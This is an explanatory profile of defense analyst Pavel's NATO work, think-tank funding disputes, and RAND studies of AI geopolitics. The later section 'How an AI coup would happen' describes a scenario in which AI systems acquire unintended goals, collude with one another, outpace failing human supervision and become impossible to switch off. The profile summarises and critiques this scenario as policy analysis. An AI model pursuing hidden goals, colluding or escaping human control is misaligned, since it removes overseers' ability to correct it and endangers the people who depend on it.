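Lviv also probably did not need an airlift, because the city is about 70 kilometers from Poland and aid was arriving by road and rail. The people in the worst danger were in besieged cities far to the east, such as Mariupol. NATO never flew the mission. Pavel and Breedlove had opened by imagining much of Kyiv in rubble in April, but Russian troops had withdrawn from around the capital by then.

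The second proposal fared better. On April 19, with Finland and Sweden considering NATO membership, Pavel and Hans Binnendijk, another former NSC official, pointed out that Russia could threaten the two countries while they waited to join. NATO's promise of collective defense covers only members, and approval by all thirty governments had in the past taken up to two years. Defense One's *NATO Will Need a Transition Plan If Finland, Sweden Ask to Join* (2022) proposes skipping the usual preliminary stages, getting quick approval from the US Senate, offering temporary security guarantees, and having ships, aircraft and troops ready in case Russia moved forces north. It also suggests reassuring Russia about access to Saint Petersburg and its northern bases, provided Russia did the same in return and the new members kept full rights.

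Emma Ashford, who worked in Pavel's own center, publicly urged NATO to reconsider admitting the two countries. The Carnegie Endowment published a narrower objection from a scholar who saw good reasons to admit them but wanted the alliance to agree on a military plan for defending them first. A promise to defend Finland's long border with Russia means little without a plan for doing so. Pavel and Binnendijk had written in detail about the months before membership but said little about the decades after it.

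Finland and Sweden both applied in May, and NATO invited them to join at its Madrid summit on June 29, as the Atlantic Council's *Securing Northern Europe within NATO* (2023) notes. Britain gave them security assurances for the interim, and the US Senate approved their membership in August by 95 votes to 1. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Events followed the plan closely, but many officials wanted the same things, and there is no evidence that the article influenced them. Pavel and Binnendijk had expected Putin to press members to delay, but the delay came mainly from Turkey and Hungary, which had their own demands.

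### Donors and a staff revolt

Both applicant governments were also funding Pavel's employer. *What think tank drama tells us about the US response*, a Vox report (Guyer, 2022), puts the donations at more than $250,000 from Sweden's foreign ministry and more than $100,000 from Finland's defense ministry. Guyer mentions them because Ashford had argued against the donors' wishes. They are just as relevant to Pavel, who argued for a faster route into NATO, and the Defense One article did not disclose them. He may well have written the same thing without the money, since he had worked on NATO enlargement in the 1990s. The Council also took money from arms makers such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin while its staff recommended new weapons.

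This criticism predated the war. In 2014 a New York Times investigation named the Council among the Washington think tanks that received large sums from foreign governments, and it quoted a lawyer who said such arrangements compromised the think tanks' appearance of academic neutrality.

The loudest dispute was about a donor who wanted less American intervention. In 2020 the Charles Koch Institute, founded by a libertarian billionaire, gave the Council about $4.5 million for the Scowcroft Center's New American Engagement Initiative, Politico reported. Pavel welcomed the program in an Atlantic Council statement (2020), saying it would challenge traditional assumptions and bring "Scowcroftian realism" into the debate.

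On March 5, 2021, two of its members published an article, *Reality Check #4*, that did challenge them. Ashford and Burrows (2021) argued that the United States should not put human rights first in its dealings with Russia and should use fewer sanctions. Four days later, 22 colleagues dissociated themselves from the article in a signed statement, writing that it "misses the mark." They objected that it treated human rights and national interests as separate.

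Some signers, speaking anonymously, blamed Koch's money. *A war over Russia has erupted at the Atlantic Council* (Lippman, 2021) quotes one who called Koch's operation a "Trojan horse". Kempe called the suggestion that a donor had shaped the article "an outrageous charge". He said the Council accepted money only if it could keep its intellectual independence, and that it needed new voices. In *Three ways of looking at a think tank kerfuffle*, Drezner (2021) thought policy, money and turf all played a part. The list of signers supports the turf explanation. Nineteen of the 22 came from the Council's Eurasia Center, which usually took the lead on Russia and had not seen the article in advance. Only one, the former ambassador Alexander Vershbow, came from Pavel's center.

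Koch's money explains less than the signers claimed. Ashford and her colleagues had held these views for years, so Koch had paid for people who already agreed with him. Such funding lets a donor influence which views a think tank's staff hold without dictating articles, and the same is true of governments that fund supporters of NATO. The initiative also won a grant in June 2021 from the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation with no such reputation (*Atlantic Council of the United States, Inc*).

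None of the press accounts describes Pavel as taking part in the quarrel, although the authors worked in his center. His public statements about the initiative were all supportive, including one welcoming another scholar to its staff. The initiative moved to the Stimson Center, a smaller think tank, in July 2022. *Atlantic Council cuts ties to Koch-funded foreign policy initiative* (Fuchs and Woodruff Swan, 2022) reports that the Council denied that Koch's name had hurt its fundraising and said the initiative's directors had asked to leave. RAND, which Pavel joined that year, had taken money from the same round of Koch grants.

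## What did Pavel do at RAND, and what did Pavel write about AI?

Pavel joined RAND in 2022 as a vice president and director of its National Security Research Division (NSRD), according to Aviation Week's *New Positions, Promotions, Honors And Elections, Sept. 12, 2022*. He also directed the National Defense Research Institute, which the division runs. The institute is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), meaning that an outside body operates it under long-term government sponsorship. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Pavel had his first defense job, also runs FFRDCs.

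According to Pavel's RAND biography, the institute's sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defense agencies and the defense intelligence organizations. Pavel had worked in the policy office within the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so he was now doing research for his old employer. RAND's *A 'Perfect Storm' of Security Risks* (2026), an interview with his successor, describes one example of the division's work, a set of war games about a long emergency inside the United States while American forces were fighting abroad. The games raised hard questions about legal authority and who should get scarce resources.

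Pavel's successor is Anu Narayanan, an engineer who specializes in risks to infrastructure and had been the division's associate director for two years. She became acting director in February 2026, and RAND (2026) announced her permanent appointment on May 26. The announcement does not mention Pavel or explain the vacancy. RAND's *Leadership* page lists Narayanan and not Pavel, though a Warsaw Security Forum profile still gives his old title. The Atlantic Council page that calls him a distinguished fellow is undated, so it does not show what he did after RAND.

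While at RAND, Pavel was first author of two publications on AI, one from 2023 with eight authors and one from 2025 with seven. Ivana Ke, Gregory Smith and Lea Sabbag co-wrote both. Neither text shows who contributed what, so the ideas in them may not all be Pavel's own.

### Four ways to control AI

In November 2023, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, observed that people were debating AI's effects on jobs, inequality and human survival, but paid less attention to which countries and companies would gain power from it. They wrote four scenarios for the near future and asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to criticize them:

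- **U.S. Companies Lead the Way.** Washington barely regulates AI. Private companies direct almost all the research money and attract most of the talent, and the government buys what they invent.
- **U.S. Government Takeover.** Fear of a catastrophe leads the government to take control of computing power, data centers, algorithms and talent, as it did for the Manhattan Project. Other governments start programs of their own, and countries without AI fall behind economically.
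- **Chinese Surprise.** Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough after years in which Western officials had played down Chinese progress.
- **Great Power Public-Private Consortium.** Governments, companies and universities around the world share money and computing power and agree on standards, and AI develops safely.

The last scenario is mostly wishful, because the paper does not explain why rival powers would share a technology that they fight over in the other three.

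Pavel and colleagues also argued that AI could itself become a geopolitical actor. Technology has always affected relations between countries, but AI might have "motives and objectives" unlike those of any government or company, and people do not understand well how it reasons or what their instructions to it may lead to. This is a serious possibility, but besides goals, an actor needs resources, a way to use them, and some protection against people switching it off. Pavel and colleagues did not discuss how AI would get these until the second publication.

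Their main advice was to prefer resilience to denial, which meant accepting that some dangerous AI will get into the wrong hands and limiting the harm, rather than trying to keep it out of them. Pavel had already favored resilience at the Atlantic Council. They thought it would matter most for biological threats, and they also wanted better protection against cyberattacks, stronger democratic institutions and plans for emergencies. They suggested clear rules on when developers are liable for harm, public data sets for research, and war games that governments and AI companies would run together. They expected humanity to "muddle through", as it had with earlier technologies, though they also listed human extinction among the possible dangers.

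### Can governments control what AI needs?

The case for resilience depended partly on a claim that AI "lacks obvious inputs that could be regulated and controlled". Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by monitoring uranium and the plants that enrich it, but the authors wrote that data and computing power are available to companies of every size.

This is the weakest claim in the 2023 text. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialized chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company dominates production of the most advanced ones. The United States had been restricting sales of such chips to China since October 2022. Pavel and his co-authors described the leading AI companies as having "vast computing resources" and imagined the US government seizing control of them, which would be impossible if computing power could not be controlled. They mentioned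 hardware controls but thought these would not be enough in the long run.

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues treat export controls on chips as one of the main ways Washington could influence how many countries and companies build advanced AI. They add that the United States does not control the supply chain alone and needs allies such as Japan and South Korea to cooperate. They do not cite the 2023 text or explain why their view changed.

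A better argument for the earlier view is that a finished model consists mainly of software, which people can copy. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that these models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, a criminal may be able to download something comparable within half a year. Chip controls can delay this, but governments would still need resilience for when the delay ends. The paper rejects only strategies aimed "solely" at denial, and that position holds up well.

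### China and the United States

The experts Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 thought China was "highly unlikely" to produce a major advance in AI, because American private companies were better at innovation. They thought China might do better at using existing AI in its workplaces, weapons and other systems.

By the middle of 2026 that judgment looked doubtful. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put Chinese models only 6 percent behind American ones in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. A model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI had also topped a ranking for coding by AI agents.

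In December the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (Qi, 2026) pointed out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking of overall ability. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. But Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. Qi thinks the new ranking is fairer because it gives more weight to difficult engineering and scientific work and uses more private questions.

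In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured the gap in time instead, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. Raschka compared open models with closed ones, but this is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the US because the best open model is Chinese and the best closed ones are American. A three-month gap can be consistent with an 18-point gap when scores are rising quickly.

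So the experts were right that China would not take the lead, at least by the end of 2026, but too confident that it would not come close. They may also have underrated Chinese research, because Qi credits Chinese companies with new algorithms and more efficient designs that brought them near the American leaders with much less computing power. The 2023 text does not define "major new advance", so it is unclear whether this work counts as one. Model rankings also don't show whether China is better at using AI.

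Some American officials and commentators have feared the opposite, that China will win the race if the United States slows down. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that this fear overestimates China's abilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than they did. The December figures support Vagle for now, but the United States would lose a three-month lead during a long pause unless China paused too.

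### Eight futures

The 2025 report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Pavel and colleagues define as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. They assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world, and ask who would gain power from it. The work took place in the Technology and Security Policy Center of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which was not Pavel's own division. RAND funded it with gifts and its own income.

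The authors first read the academic literature. They found little theory, so they added statements from industry, journalists and technologists. Then they drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and revised the scenarios. They chose the futures with the largest potential effects, whether likely or not, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. Pavel had worked on the Pentagon's study of strategic shocks for much the same reason.

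They also drew on assumption-based planning, a method that RAND researchers published in 1993. A planner lists everything that must be true for a plan to work, asks which assumptions could fail, and chooses "signposts", events that would show one of them failing. For instance, a plan to keep advanced chips from China assumes that allies will cooperate, and an ally resuming sales would be a signpost. Pavel and colleagues set out the assumptions behind each scenario in detail but name few specific signposts, so an official could use the report to think about the eight futures but would have trouble telling which one was approaching.

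The scenarios differ in how centralized AGI development is and in who comes out stronger. High costs and strict controls would leave development to a few actors, while cheap training or stolen models would open it to many.

| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the chips and data they need | **The New '90s:** Washington controls AGI in close partnership with US companies, and others trail by more than a year |
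| US adversaries gain | **Cold War 2:** China and the United States build roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear military and economic edge | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI helps China control society and win influence abroad, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States |
| Both lose | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and radicals, and governments cannot cope | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape human control and become the dominant power |
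| AGI is halted | **The Corked Bottle:** after a serious accident, countries sign a treaty restricting AGI | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears falling behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan |

Some of the scenarios do not fit their places in the grid. In The Corked Bottle, the United States and China secretly keep developing AGI, so the treaty only slows it. Mushroom Cloud Computing ends with a growing danger of war, but Pavel and his co-authors do not describe how the war would stop AI. They acknowledge that their two variables affect each other and that the list is incomplete.

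Mushroom Cloud Computing also shows a danger in the chip controls discussed elsewhere in the paper. The paper compares China's position to that of Japan in 1941, when American sanctions helped convince the Japanese government that war was better than decline. China has nuclear weapons and much closer economic ties to the rest of the world than Japan had, which might restrain it. But the controls that help the United States in The New '90s could give China a reason to fight in Mushroom Cloud Computing. The paper does not try to answer how tight the controls can be before they become dangerous, which is probably the most important practical question the scenarios raise.

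### How an AI coup would happen

The AGI Coup develops the earlier idea that AI could become an actor. A few companies race to build AGI and use it to speed up their own research until their systems are clearly superhuman. Militaries come to depend on these systems, and anyone more cautious falls behind. The companies have rushed their safeguards, and the systems begin to cooperate in pursuit of their own goals. People let them make more and more decisions, and eventually society relies on them so heavily that nobody can switch them off.

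For this to happen, AI systems must have a goal their makers did not intend. Pavel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI learned the wrong goal, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agents would seek power. Human supervision must also fail. People tend to trust an automated judgment when they have to decide quickly or cannot easily check it, and some companies plan to have AI supervise more advanced AI, which could let errors build up.

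The systems must then be able to conspire. Early research suggests that language models can collude, but the authors say their scenario requires collusion on a much larger scale than anyone has shown. Finally, the conspiracy must be strong enough to overthrow governments. The authors say this is hard to assess and do not try to explain how it would happen.

The scenario therefore has the least support at its most important step. The paper also mentions a "highly speculative" route in which people voluntarily hand over authority because AI runs things more efficiently. But this route would have made a stronger scenario because it needs neither a conspiracy nor a coup, so fewer things have to go wrong at once.

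### Limits and a later study

Pavel and his colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They do not claim to cover every future, and a scenario is of little use if its assumptions turn out to be false. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may give too much weight to technical matters and share the experts' blind spots. The interviews helped shape the final eight scenarios, but the interviewees never saw them. The researchers showed the interviewees an earlier set, which was mainly about whether humans would manage to govern AGI. Only one scenario from that set, The Corked Bottle, kept its name.

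The authors say they offer no specific policy recommendations, but they conclude that the United States should invest in AI research and talent, build alliances around shared rules for AGI, and develop ways to make it safe. Few people in Washington would have disagreed with such general advice. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter for policymakers, repeated the authors' call to start preparing immediately but left out their warning that the scenarios might be unlikely.

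The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a study of the same subject in August 2026. The authors of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also assume that AGI exists or is about to, but they do not think that building it first would automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to find uses for AGI that were worth the cost and turn them into wealth and power, and sometimes it might fail. They describe five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

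- faster economic growth
- more influence over information
- new military capabilities
- loss of control over AI
- political effects

They then follow the choices each government would face as AGI approaches, when one country has it, and when both do.

Pavel and colleagues had raised part of this problem in their first scenario, noting that the United States would need to adopt AGI quickly and that a country close behind might benefit just as much as the leader. But in most of the other scenarios, they assume that AGI brings power. The CNAS study is more useful for understanding how a government would gain from AGI, but it concentrates on two governments, while the RAND report covers a wider range of actors, including companies, criminals and AI itself.

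CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming more important to Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. If that is right, China is less likely to join the all-out race in Cold War 2 or risk a war over AGI. The finding also fits the expectation of Pavel's experts in 2023 that China would be strongest in using AI.

The CNAS paper gives much more specific advice than RAND's. It recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, talk to China about AGI, soften AGI's effects on society, and prepare to steal or copy the technology if China builds it first. It also recommends that Washington track the inputs to AGI, which would make little sense if governments couldn't identify any.
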